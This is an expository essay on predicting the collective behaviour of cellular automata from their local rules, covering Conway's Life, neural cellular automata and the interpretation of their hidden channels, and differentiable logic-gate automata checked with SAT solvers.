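# Reading a Learned Cell Rule and Predicting What the Collective Will Do

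## Cellular automata, trained rules and the questions asked of them

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states by one shared rule, based only on their own states and those of their neighbours. The best-known example is the Game of Life. The Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised it, and the columnist Martin Gardner popularised it in *The Game of Life, Part I* (1970). It runs on an unbounded square grid, where every cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

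Although this rule is fully known, people learned its most famous consequences by watching it run. The glider is a group of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. LifeWiki's *Glider* recounts that in late 1969 Conway's group was following the R-pentomino, a starting pattern of five live cells, by hand when Richard Guy noticed at step 69 that a piece of it was "walking". Conway followed the same pattern for 460 steps and could not tell whether it would settle. It settles after 1,103 steps, having sent off six gliders.

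Conway also wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever. After long experiment, he had chosen a rule for which no starting pattern could easily be proved to grow without limit. In November 1970 a group at MIT disproved the conjecture. One of its members, Bill Gosper, had found a gun, a pattern that fires a new glider every 30 steps, so the population grows without limit.

Oscillators, patterns that return to their starting state after a fixed number of steps, took much longer. Brown, Karpovich and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* that Life has oscillators of every period. Twelve periods were still missing at the turn of the millennium, and searchers had found the last two, 19 and 41, by July 2023. Researchers answered the same question sooner for two close relatives of Life, in 1997 for the version in which live cells with zero or one neighbour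 also survive, and in 2010 for the version in which those with four do. A reader glancing at the three rules could not tell which case would be hardest.

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) takes a more optimistic view of Life, calling it natively interpretable because practitioners can lay out gliders and stable blocks as signals and memory, and an observer can then read the resulting machine off the grid. That is fair for a grid whose parts someone has already catalogued, but people compiled that catalogue by running the rule.

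### From the local rule to the global map

Faldor and Cully (2024), in *CAX*, a software library for cellular automata, give the standard definitions. A cell x has a state from some set S. Its neighbourhood N(x) is the fixed arrangement of cells that can affect it, usually including x itself. The local rule φ is the function that gives a cell's next state from the states in its neighbourhood. A configuration c is the states of all cells at one moment. Applying φ at every cell at once produces the next configuration, and the function from one whole configuration to the next is the global map Φ:

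Φ(c)(x) = φ(the states that c assigns to N(x)), for every cell x.

Whoever inspects a rule is looking at φ. Nearly everything one wants to know concerns Φ, and usually Φ applied over and over.

When the states are discrete, φ has a rule table, which lists its output for each possible neighbourhood. Life's table has 2⁹ = 512 rows, because each of the nine cells in a neighbourhood can take two values. *A New Kind of Network* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026) notes that this makes 2⁵¹² rules possible for the same neighbourhood. Only 262,144 of them depend, as Life does, on just the cell's own state and the number of its live neighbours.

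The smallest family that people study at length has one row of cells, two states, and a neighbourhood made up of the cell and its two immediate neighbours. Three binary cells form eight patterns, so a table has eight rows and there are 2⁸ = 256 tables, known as the elementary rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *More Cellular Automata*, numbers them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. The neighbourhoods go in order from 111 down to 000. In binary, 110 is 01101110, and so rule 110 is this table:

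| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single live cell, rule 110 turns the row into 11, then 111, then 1101, then 11111. The rule table alone shows how the edges will move at every step. The entry for 001 is 1, so the left edge advances one cell per step. The entry for 100 is 0, while those for 010 and 110 are 1, so the right edge never moves. The pattern between the edges is harder to predict from the table. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed that rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can.

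Another rule with a table of the same size is far easier to predict. In *Cellular Automata* (1983), Wolfram described rule 90, which makes each cell the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2 (1 if exactly one of them is alive, otherwise 0). Starting from a single live cell, it produces Pascal's triangle with every odd entry replaced by 1 and every even entry by 0. Anyone can therefore work out row 1,024 without computing the rows before it. That row has exactly two live cells, each 1,024 places from the starting cell. This shortcut comes from the algebra of addition, not from the small size of the table.

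### A rule found by training

Conway chose a rule and then watched what it did. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) did the reverse, choosing a picture and training a rule to grow it. Their system is a neural cellular automaton (NCA), a cellular automaton whose local rule is a small trained neural network. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*, Alexander Mordvintsev, a researcher at Google, compared the task to designing a brick such that many of them, shaken together for long enough, build a cathedral.

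Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) describe the 2020 design in full in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*. Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. The four visible channels are red, green, blue and alpha. Alpha is opacity and also indicates whether the cell is alive. The other twelve are hidden. Training does not score them directly, and the cells can use them for any purpose. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that the method does not work without such extra variables.

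One update has four stages.

1. Perception. Three fixed filters pass over each channel in the 3×3 block around the cell. One copies the cell's own value. The other two, called Sobel filters, estimate how steeply the channel changes from left to right and from top to bottom. Three filters on 16 channels give a list p of 48 numbers.
2. Computation. A network f turns p into a proposed change for each of the 16 channels. It has one layer of 128 units, each of which outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and then a layer of 16 outputs.
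3. Random masking. Each cell adds its proposed change with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays as it was.
4. Alive masking. A cell counts as alive if some cell in its 3×3 block has alpha above 0.1. Any cell that fails this test, before the update or after it, has all its channels set to zero.

For cell i at step t, this comes to

sᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ(t) · [ sᵢ(t) + mᵢ(t) · f(pᵢ(t)) ],

where s is the list of 16 channels, m is 1 or 0 by the toss of a coin, and a is 1 for a cell that passes both alive tests and 0 otherwise. The first layer of f has 48 × 128 = 6,144 weights and the second 128 × 16 = 2,048. That makes 8,192, plus at most 144 constant terms, or biases, hence the usual figure of about 8,000 parameters.

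Two properties of the rule follow from its wiring, whatever the weights. The network receives only two weighted differences per channel from the eight neighbours, so adding the same amount to a hidden channel in all eight doesn't change what the cell computes. A cell's next state can also depend on a 5×5 block, although the filters cover only 3×3, because the second alive test uses the neighbours' new alpha values, which depend on neighbours of their own. The local rule therefore includes the alive masks as well as the network.

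Nobody specifies what a cell should do in a given neighbourhood; training adjusts the rule based on the end result. It starts from a single live seed cell and runs the rule for a random number of steps between 64 and 96. Such a run of many steps from a starting configuration is called a rollout. Training then compares the visible channels with the target picture and works backwards through all the steps to adjust the weights. It also starts rollouts from a pool of 1,024 earlier results, so that the rule has to maintain a finished picture as well as grow one. In the version meant to regenerate, it erases patches of some starting grids.

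The design is still in use. *NCPU* (2026) keeps the 16 channels, the 128 units and the update probability of 0.5 for automata that act as logic gates and adders, though with wider filters. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) uses 32 channels and 12,416 parameters. These networks are small enough to print in full, but their rule tables are far too large. Even if each channel took only 256 values, a table over nine cells of 16 channels would need 2¹¹⁵² rows. A direct translation of Life into a network needs far fewer parameters, 25, according to simulations by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon cited in Quanta Magazine, although training a network to find that circuit is harder.

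### Four questions about one rule

A person who claims to understand a rule may be claiming any of four things.

The most modest question is what a cell will do next, given its neighbourhood. Inspecting the rule gives an exact answer, but only for one neighbourhood at a time. For Life, one counts neighbours; for an NCA, one puts 48 numbers through the network and samples the random update. A person can remember Life's whole rule table as two sentences, but the NCA's eight thousand weights come with no such summary, and finding one is a research problem.

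The next question is what a particular grid will do in T steps. The general method is to run it. For an NCA of this size, 96 steps on a grid of 72×72 cells take about four billion multiplications, a small load for a modern processor. Inspecting the rule gives a limit on how far influence can travel, which is one cell per step in Life and at most two in the growing NCA. In favorable cases, such as rule 90, it also gives a formula for the result. Under random masking, a single run is only one sample, so the answer should be the distribution of outcomes over many runs.

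Stopping a run early and extrapolating can also make a working rule look like a failure. Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026), in *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics*, trained 48 growing NCAs on three pictures. All of them ended close to their targets, but the models that grew a smiling face with every cell updating at each step were further from it around steps 10 to 15 than at the start.

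The unbounded question of what happens from every start, for ever, on grids of every size is far more ambitious. One run can prove that something exists, as each new oscillator did, or disprove a claim that something never happens, as the glider gun did, but no number of runs can prove that something never happens. Good behaviour over a finite run also guarantees little about what follows. Of the 2020 growing NCAs that Mordvintsev and colleagues trained only to reach the picture, some exploded when left running, some decayed and some stayed almost stable.

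The gun grows forever on an infinite plane, but endless growth is impossible on a finite grid. A grid of N two-state cells has only 2ᴺ configurations, so under a fixed rule with no randomness it must eventually repeat itself.

A proof can sometimes establish facts about a cellular automaton that running it cannot. Gardner reports that Conway proved that no finite pattern in Life can travel horizontally or vertically into empty space faster than one cell every two steps. This limit applies even to patterns nobody has drawn yet. But Conway needed an argument to prove it, and for some classes of question about cellular automata, no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

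The remaining question is about robustness, meaning what happens when a cell fails or the timing of updates changes. Timing is easy to overlook because the local rule does not specify it. Life uses synchronous updating, in which all cells update at once. A blinker, which is three live cells in a row, then alternates between horizontal and vertical forever. Suppose instead that the cells update one at a time, beginning with an end cell. That cell has one live neighbour, so it dies. The other two now have one live neighbour each, and no dead cell has the three it needs to come alive. Both die in turn, so the oscillator disappears even though the local rule has not changed.

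The effect of a fault can also depend on its exact position. Gardner describes a field of evenly spaced blocks, each a stable square of four live cells, to which Robert Wainwright added a single live cell. When the extra cell touched the corners of four blocks, the field repaired itself in two steps. In another position, it set off a collapse that spread outwards at one cell per step, probably for ever. Wolfram (1986), in *cellular automaton properties*, found that one-cell changes always die out under some rules, stay local under others and spread without limit under others still. Wainwright's field shows that such broad classes cannot be relied on to predict the effect of a particular fault.

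During NCA training, the random mask makes updating asynchronous, meaning that only some of the cells update at each step. *Emergent Dynamics in Neural Cellular Automata* (2024) describes this as important for the automata to behave well. It isn't essential, because half of the 48 models that Sato and colleagues trained updated synchronously and still grew their pictures. But they trained separate models for synchronous and asynchronous updating, so whether a rule trained with one still works with the other has to be tested.

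A person who has the rule must predict what the collective will do and say how far to trust that prediction. "This rule grows a lizard" usually means only that the picture looked right after 96 steps, starting from a particular seed on a 72×72 grid, with each cell updating half the time. That evidence doesn't cover a longer run, a different start, a bigger grid or a broken cell. Extending the claim to any of these cases requires a proof, a test or a coarser description of the collective that supports it.

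## Reading the hidden channels of a trained rule

Two grids can show the same lizard and still develop differently, because the next update depends on the hidden channels as well as the colours. Predicting what a trained rule will do therefore requires knowing what its cells store in those channels. Nobody has assigned these values a meaning, so researchers look for one by plotting the channels, computing statistics on them, training a second model to extract information from them, overwriting them, or transplanting them into another automaton. Plots and statistics only describe the states, while the other methods come closer to showing whether the states affect how the grid develops.

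### Plots and statistics

Much of the recent evidence comes from automata that classify handwritten digits. The design goes back to *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, in which ten channels of each cell hold its prediction of which digit the whole image shows. Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, trained such classifiers with about 9,800 parameters each. Channel 0 holds the image, channels 1 to 10 hold the prediction, and channels 11 to 15 are hidden. They trained on 1 to 100 examples of each digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 images, and repeated the experiments with 100 random seeds.

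The automata passed 80% accuracy with about four examples per digit. Three other networks of the same size, one recurrent and two feed-forward, needed ten or eleven. The automata also led on digits shrunk to 75% and 50% of their size, but not on digits shrunk to 25%.

The researchers then plotted the hidden channels for a handwritten 4 at full and half size. At both sizes, channel 14 marked the places where strokes meet and channel 12 marked the edges. They call these features scale-invariant and argue that local communication makes this unavoidable, because a cell cannot memorise global coordinates. The growing automata of 2020 are a counterexample. Their cells also communicate only locally, yet they form a head at one end of the lizard and a tail at the other, so cells can acquire information about their position over many steps.

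In October, Guichard and Nichele (2026) published a larger set of plots in *MetaLearnNCA*, which couples two automata with about 118,000 parameters in total. One classifies characters. The other uses the classifier's errors on a few labelled examples to produce a "spatial program" of 24 channels, which stay fixed while the classifier works on new images. The plots show these 24 channels and the 22 internal channels that the classifier keeps updating. Guichard and Nichele describe program channel 5 as spot attention, 13 and 21 as positive and negative shape matching, and 23 as a compound feature. They call the classifier's own channels chaotic and suggest that these may represent some higher-order feature.

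"Chaotic" here describes how the pictures look. In mathematics, a system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, and the authors did not measure this growth. Each cell also skips half its updates at random, which alone could make a channel look irregular. A better test would be to run two copies from almost identical states, with the same random choices, and see whether they drift apart.

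Plotting hidden channels over time can reveal changes that a single picture cannot show. Masumori and colleagues found that hidden states in eight lizard-growing automata kept changing long after the lizard had formed. Each channel's average value had its own pattern across the body, but the fluctuations were strongest in the same few places in all 16 channels, mostly near edges and protrusions. The fluctuations persisted even when every cell updated at every step, so random masking cannot be the only cause.

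Guichard and Nichele also measured how much the channels of their September classifiers vary from cell to cell. For a group of channels C at step t, their spatial variance is

V_t(C) = the average, over images and over channels c in C, of (1/HW) Σ (x_c − μ_c)²,

where the sum runs over all cells of an H×W grid, x_c is the value of channel c in a cell, and μ_c is that channel's mean over the grid. In the hidden channels the variance rose quickly and then levelled off. In the vote channels it stayed near zero. The authors infer a division of labour in which the hidden channels absorb the complexity of the shape and leave the vote uniform. But the cells are supposed to agree on a digit, so a uniform vote is simply what success looks like. The hidden variance is more informative, since it shows that these channels differ between cells and then settle, though not what the differences are for.

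### Whether low similarity means separate roles

Guichard and Nichele also measure how similar the channels are to each other. They treat each channel's map as a list of 784 numbers and take the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones. The average over all pairs of hidden channels converged to about zero. They conclude that the automaton eliminates redundancy and forces the channels into specialised, non-overlapping roles.

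An average similarity of zero doesn't show that the channels are distinct, because individual pairs can still be nearly identical. Suppose two of the five channels show a pattern A, two show an unrelated pattern B, and the last shows B with its sign reversed. Of the ten pairs, two have similarity 1, two have −1 and six have 0, so the average is zero even though three of the five channels are redundant. Pure noise would also give an average near zero, since two independent random maps of 784 cells typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

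Even if the value for every pair were close to zero, the channels could still work only in combination. Masumori and colleagues measured how much information pairs of channels carry about their own next values. The largest part was synergy, information available only from both channels together. Information unique to one channel was about half as large, and information that both carried was about ten times smaller. The low overlap agrees with Guichard and Nichele's view, but the high synergy suggests that describing the channels one at a time will miss much of what they do.

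Low similarity between hidden channels isn't a general property of trained automata either. In the 48 automata that Sato and colleagues trained to grow pictures, the hidden channels all start at one in the seed cell. Groups of channels with similar maps had begun to form by steps 8 to 16 and were stable from about steps 32 to 64. Automata trained on the same lizard with different random seeds differed in how many groups they had and which channels belonged together.

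### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal states while the network stays fixed. If it succeeds, the states contain the information in a form the probe can extract. Tesfaldet, Nowrouzezahrai and Pal (*Attention-based Neural Cellular Automata*, 2022) trained automata to remove noise from images, then trained linear probes to recognise each image's class from the final hidden states. For comparison, they trained classifiers directly on the pixels.

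| Classifier | MNIST digits | FashionMNIST clothing | CIFAR10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on raw pixels | 93.0% | 84.7% | 39.0% |
| Linear, on hidden states | 96.7% | 89.7% | 50.2% |
| Two layers with 1,000 hidden units, on raw pixels | 98.5% | 89.6% | 49.7% |

The hidden states make the class easier to extract with a linear classifier. Some of the gain may come from the probe's size, because it had 327,700 weights and the linear classifier on MNIST pixels had only 10,300. An untrained automaton with the same number of channels would be a fairer comparison. These results also don't show that the rule uses the class, since it was trained only to remove noise.

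Work on language models shows that a probe's score, good or bad, is weak evidence on its own. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined ten combinations of model and task in which adding a vector to the internal state steered the model towards the right answer, although a standard readout could not find that answer there. A more flexible, nonlinear probe found it in five of them, but every decoder the researchers tried failed in the other five. They also trained control probes to catch memorisation, which showed that six apparent successes relied on shortcuts.

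### Overwriting channels

To find out whether the rule uses a channel, researchers have to change the channel and watch the result. They can set it to zero, add noise, or use activation patching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding one saved from another. Patching uses values the network has actually produced, whereas zero may never occur there in normal runs. With a cellular automaton, researchers must also decide how long to keep the change in place, because the rule may restore what was there.

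In MetaLearnNCA, Guichard and Nichele added random noise throughout the run to one of the classifier's internal channels at a time. Accuracy on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, started at 98.0%. It stayed above 94% for most channels and fell to between 92% and 94% for a few, such as channels 20, 22 and 26. Setting a single program channel to zero lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 to 3 points from a baseline of 97.0%. These results all come from one test seed.

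The authors take the program results as evidence of a redundant code, a month after concluding that their simpler classifiers eliminate redundancy. The systems differ, so both claims could be true. But removing channels one at a time cannot distinguish a channel with a backup from one that hardly matters. That requires removing several together. The program is not immune to damage. Two small patches of noise through all 24 channels, covering less than 13% of the grid, lowered its average accuracy to 81.8%.

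One trained model can also produce different programs that perform about equally well. Guichard and Nichele ran the same model twice on MNIST with different labelled examples, starting noise and random updates. The runs reached 91.92% and 91.93% accuracy, but their program values differed by 0.20 on average and by up to 1.2 in places. A detailed explanation of one program might therefore not fit another, even when the weights are the same.

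Masumori and colleagues overwrote updates by place and size instead of by channel. They damaged a lizard and then blocked small updates, those averaging 0.01 or less across the channels, beyond a chosen distance from the wound. Larger changes could still spread. Across eight trained models, repair was significantly worse when small updates could occur only within 13 cells of the damage. At 14 cells, a range that includes about 74% of the living cells, the effect was no longer significant. This shows that many of the small updates far from a wound contribute to repair, so a prediction based only on the cells near the wound would be unreliable. Eight models are too few to prove that the cells beyond 14 are irrelevant.

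In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), researchers changed combinations of channels by multiplying the 16 values in every living cell by the same trained matrix at every step, leaving the rule unchanged. One matrix, A, removed the lizard's tail. They then varied its strength k by using kA + (1 − k)I, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. As k fell from 1 to 0 the tail returned, and with a negative k it grew longer than normal. A matrix trained to remove the head also removed the white colouring on the back, so the head and the colouring may share some internal structure. These matrices act on both the colours and the hidden channels, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

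### Transplanting hidden states

The simplest transplant copies cells from one place to another within a single trained automaton. Greydanus, in *studying growth* (2022), grew a newt, copied the light upper part of its eye onto its belly and froze the copied cells. Within 25 steps, the belly cells below had formed the dark lower half of the eye. The states in the patch were therefore enough to make ordinary belly cells develop differently. The graft included both colours and hidden channels, so a second graft of the hidden channels alone would be needed to find out which the neighbours responded to.

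Guichard and Nichele moved hidden states between models. They ran a trained "teacher" on a digit, then copied its five hidden channels into a "student" with different weights, which started from that state on the same digit. This gives the student 5 × 784 = 3,920 extra numbers per image.

In one experiment, the student received these states for the first 1,500 of its 3,000 training iterations and then went without them. It passed 80% with between three and four examples per digit, a small improvement on about four. In another, it received them throughout training and testing and far outperformed the other models at every number of examples. This comparison is uneven because the teacher had learned from the whole MNIST training set. Its hidden states evidently carry a good deal of what it learned, but the result is little evidence about learning from a few examples.

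The most interesting teacher was trained on only some of the digits, and the paper is inconsistent about which. It gives the training digits as 0–5 and the unseen digits as 6–9, but it also calls the teacher's data "5-way", which would mean five classes. If the range excludes its last number, as ranges often do in programming, the teacher wasn't trained on 5 either. The student was trained on a few examples of all ten digits and still did well. Guichard and Nichele conclude that the hidden channels capture general shape features and not templates for particular digits.

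This is plausible, but they report no comparison with an untrained teacher. Even random local filters turn an image into patterns that a trained student may be able to use. The student also receives the image, so it could learn the unseen digits partly by itself. Separate scores for those digits, with and without the transplant, would show how much the teacher contributed.

Another difficulty is that the student trains on the transplanted states, so like a powerful probe, it can learn whatever code the teacher happens to use. The authors reply that the student is more than a readout because its hidden states keep changing after the transplant. They do change, but finding out whether the changes help would require freezing those states and measuring the loss of accuracy.

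### Why a channel number has no fixed meaning

A student has to learn its teacher's code because nothing fixes that code in advance. In the standard architecture, one can mix the hidden channels almost at will without any visible effect. Let h be the list of hidden values in a cell and M any invertible matrix, and replace h by h′ = Mh. The first layer of the network computes

z = (terms from the visible channels) + Σⱼ Bⱼ(Kⱼ∗h),

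where Kⱼ∗h is the result of applying fixed filter j to each hidden channel, and Bⱼ holds the weights on that result. The second layer then changes the hidden values by Δh = C·max(0, z), leaving out a constant term that one can treat in the same way. The new rule follows in four steps.

1. A filter adds up values across neighbouring cells, while M adds up values across channels. Since every channel has the same filters, the order makes no difference, and Kⱼ∗(Mh) = M(Kⱼ∗h).
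2. Replace Bⱼ by BⱼM⁻¹. The two matrices cancel, so z is the same as before.
3. Replace C by MC. The hidden values now change by MΔh, so h′ = Mh still holds after the update. The visible channels change exactly as they did.
4. The random mask and the alive masks act on whole cells, so mixing the channels inside a cell doesn't affect them.

If the starting values are mixed the same way, both rules produce the same picture at every step. With 12 hidden channels, M has 144 entries, and almost any values work. One can even add a multiple of a visible channel to a hidden one and adjust the two layers to compensate, so a copy of the input digit could appear in any hidden channel.

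The equations of MetaLearnNCA have this form, with four filters, so the argument covers the classifier's 22 internal channels. It also covers the September classifiers if their channels all share the same filters. Suppose that channel 12 shows edges and channel 14 shows crossings, with a cosine of zero, and that the edge pattern is three times as strong. If we replace the two channels with their sum and difference, each new channel shows both edges and crossings, and their cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, but the automaton classifies every digit as before. The meaning of channel 14 and its resemblance to channel 12 therefore depend on a choice of coordinates that the behaviour does not determine. Mixing a single noisy channel into the others could likewise make them all look chaotic.

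Some designs restrict this freedom. If the seed's hidden values must all equal one, M must leave them unchanged, but 132 of its 144 numbers are still free. Masumori and colleagues tried a variant in which each channel skips updates independently, which allows only reordering and rescaling, and their results were similar. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* clips every channel to between −3 and 3, and *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) rounds every channel to +1 or −1 after training. Both restrictions leave only reordering and changes of sign. The automata in *BraiNCA* (2026) update their six hidden channels through gates that act on each channel separately, which has much the same effect. In *EngramNCA* (2025), Guichard, Reimers and colleagues gave cells private memory channels that a second automaton modifies, so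 mixing them with the public channels would change the design.

Training can also favour some coordinates over others without forbidding any. Tesfaldet and colleagues penalised hidden values outside the range from −1 to 1. The widely used Adam optimiser adjusts its step size for each weight separately, so it treats different mixtures of channels differently. Such pressures may give single channels a natural meaning. If so, the same roles should reappear when training starts from another seed, but the groupings that Sato and colleagues found did not reappear.

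Several findings hold however the channels are mixed. The best accuracy a linear probe can reach stays the same, because its weights can absorb M⁻¹. Some matrix still removes the lizard's tail, although its entries change with the coordinates. Fluctuations that occur at the same spots in every channel also occur there in every mixture. Cell states also occupy the same number of dimensions, which Sato and colleagues estimated at about 3 to 6 out of 16 for mature automata and about 12 for random states. Their estimate relies on cosine distances, however, so it could shift a little.

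Interventions can likewise avoid singling out channels. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines an intervention that selects a set of perpendicular directions in the hidden state and replaces the values along them with those from another input. Rotating the coordinates does not change the result of a search over all such directions, but stretching them can, because it changes which directions are perpendicular.

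The 128 units in the first layer are also worth examining. The derivation leaves z unchanged, so a map of where each unit is active on the lizard is the same for every mixture of the hidden channels. One can renumber or rescale these units, but not blend them freely, because each sets its own negative sums to zero. A statement such as "this unit is active only along the tail" therefore describes the rule itself, and one can test it by switching the unit off.

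## Training the rule as a logic circuit

A network's hidden channels can be mixed freely because they hold real numbers, but a circuit of logic gates leaves much less freedom. A logic gate takes one or more bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. For example, AND returns 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and XOR returns 1 when exactly one of them is. If every channel holds a bit and the local rule is a circuit, the rule has a finite rule table, and a computer can check some claims about it for every possible neighbourhood. The hidden bits can still be recoded, for example by replacing h₁ with h₁ XOR h₂ and undoing the change wherever a gate reads h₁, but only finitely many such recodings exist.

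A logic circuit is hard to train with gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments and needs to know how each one would affect the result, but an AND gate can't be adjusted slightly.

### Softening the gates, then hardening them

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by training a continuous version of a circuit, then converting it to discrete logic gates.

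1. Wiring. The gates stand in layers, and each gate takes two inputs from the layer before. A random choice fixes these connections before training, and they never change.
2. Choice of gate. Two bits have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible two-input gates. Each position in the circuit has 16 adjustable numbers w, which give every gate i a probability pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ).
3. Continuous stand-ins. During training, values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a formula replaces each gate. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, and NOT A becomes 1 − a. At 0 and 1 these formulas agree exactly with the real gates. The output of a position is the average of all 16 formulas, weighted by their probabilities.
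4. Hardening. After training, each position keeps only its likeliest gate, and all values are bits again.

Suppose training has made one position 70% AND and 30% XOR. Its output is 0.7ab + 0.3(a + b − 2ab), which is 0.7 for inputs 1 and 1, and 0.3 for inputs 1 and 0. If the second output should be 1, moving a little probability from AND to XOR brings it closer, and gradient descent can make that change. Hardening the position now would make it a plain AND, which outputs 1 for the first pair of inputs and 0 for the second.

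The softened network and the hardened circuit can therefore behave differently. On MNIST, Petersen and colleagues found an accuracy gap of less than 0.1%, because most positions had settled on one gate. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) describes more trouble with CIFAR-10 photographs, where almost half of the network stayed unused. Adding random noise during training cut the gap by 98%. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that even without a gap, the most likely gate at each position may not give the best circuit.

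In a cellular automaton, small differences between the soft circuit and the hardened one can build up, because the output of each step is the input to the next. A position that is 95% a copy of its input and 5% the constant 0 passes on 0.95 of what it receives. After 20 steps a 1 has shrunk to 0.36, while in the hardened circuit it is still 1. Bührer, Plesner and colleagues built networks of this kind that feed their output back in, to turn one sequence into another (*Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, 2025). According to *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic* (2026), they did not address the fragility of hardening in such networks. This gap makes training harder, but it doesn't weaken a check made on the hardened circuit afterwards, because that is the circuit that will run.

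### A circuit in every cell

*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) used softened gates to train local rules. Its system, DiffLogic CA, keeps the two main stages of an NCA's update, perception and computation, but builds both from gates. Several small circuits, called kernels, handle perception. Each kernel's wiring is designed to combine the central cell with its neighbours, and training chooses the gates. In the Life experiment, a kernel has layers of eight, four, two and one gates, which reduce a 3×3 block to one bit. Each kernel processes every channel separately. The update circuit then takes the cell's own bits and all the kernel outputs and produces the cell's next bits directly, whereas a growing NCA computes a change and adds it to the cell's current state.

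Miotti and colleagues trained circuits for four tasks. In the table, "listed gates" is the sum of the layer sizes they give, counting each kernel once. "Active gates" excludes gates that only pass on one of their inputs.

| Task | Training grid | Bits per cell | Steps | Listed gates | Active gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 3×3 | 1 | 1 | 2,415 | 336 |
| Checkerboard | 16×16 | 8 | 20 | 3,040 | 22 |
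| Lizard outline | 20×20 | 128 | 12 | 4,540 | 577 |
| Coloured stripes | 14×14 | 64 | 30 | 4,600 | 465 |

For Life they report a total of 3,199 gates, which does not match the layers they list.

The researchers tested the checkerboard, which has squares of 2×2 cells, the most. Training starts each rollout from random bits and scores only one visible bit per cell, at step 20. The circuit had 22 active gates, but only five remained after the researchers removed those with no connection to the output. The circuit also produced the pattern on a 64×64 grid in 80 steps. It kept the pattern when they permanently disabled a large portion of the cells, and in a separate test it repaired the pattern after they switched disabled cells back on.

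They then let a random 60% of the cells update at each step. The circuit trained with synchronous updating still reached the target. A second circuit, trained with asynchronous updating, reached it within 50 steps. It also made fewer errors than the first when the researchers disabled a random 10×10 region of the 64×64 grid at every step. These results are for one very regular pattern, and Miotti and colleagues report no damage or timing tests for the lizard or the stripes.

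A hand-built circuit shows how so few gates can be enough. In a single row that should repeat 1100, each cell has two bits, p and q. At every step, a cell copies its left neighbour's p into its own q and sets its own p to the opposite of its left neighbour's q. Each p then ends up opposite to the p two cells to its left, as the pattern requires. If positions beyond the edge count as 0, the first cell is correct after one step, the second after two, and so on along the row. Another pair of bits does the same from bottom to top, and the visible bit is the XOR of the two p's. Apart from copying, this takes three gates: two NOTs and an XOR.

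Anyone can predict this circuit's behaviour from the rule alone. It finishes a 16×16 grid in 17 steps and a 64×64 grid in 65, from any starting configuration. Correct values spread in from the left and from below, overwriting temporary damage. The order of updates doesn't matter as long as every cell keeps updating. A permanently dead cell is more serious, because the cell to its right restarts the pattern as if it were at the edge. The trained circuit may work similarly, since its pattern also spreads from bottom left to top right, but it apparently copes better with dead cells.

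The lizard grows from a central seed, and the circuit trained on a 20×20 grid also grew it on a 40×40 one. The coloured stripes depend on the grid's edges, because every cell starts with all its bits at 0 and only the edges can make one cell differ from another. We can therefore predict, without running the circuit, that a 100×100 grid would have no stripes in the middle after 30 steps. Influence travels one cell per step, so all cells more than 30 cells from an edge would still be identical.

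### Checking every case

Because each cell holds one bit, Life's rule table has only 512 neighbourhoods. Miotti and colleagues trained the circuit on all of them, and it gets every one right. In this case, a perfect training score proves that the circuit and Conway's rule are the same function, so the gliders and blocks they then saw on a larger grid had to appear. The circuit is also as hard to predict as Life, and there are questions about its behaviour that no algorithm can answer in general.

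With eight bits in each of nine cells, the truth table has 2⁷² rows, about 4.7 × 10²¹. A computer that tested a billion rows per second would need about 150,000 years to check them all. Pruning can make the check easy again. The pruned checkerboard circuit has five two-input gates and otherwise only copies bits. Those gates can read at most ten different bits, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases cover everything they compute.

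The lizard's 577 gates offer no such obvious shortcut. For a circuit like this one can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a formula, or proves that none exist. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and a clause holds if at least one of its conditions does. A gate is easy to translate. For c = a AND b, three clauses are enough:

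- a is 1, or c is 0;
- b is 1, or c is 0;
- a is 0, or b is 0, or c is 1.

One writes such clauses for every gate, adds the negation of the claim, and runs the solver. Any solution is a neighbourhood in which the claim fails. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the claim holds in every neighbourhood. The same method can show that a pruned circuit matches the original, by proving that no input makes their outputs differ.

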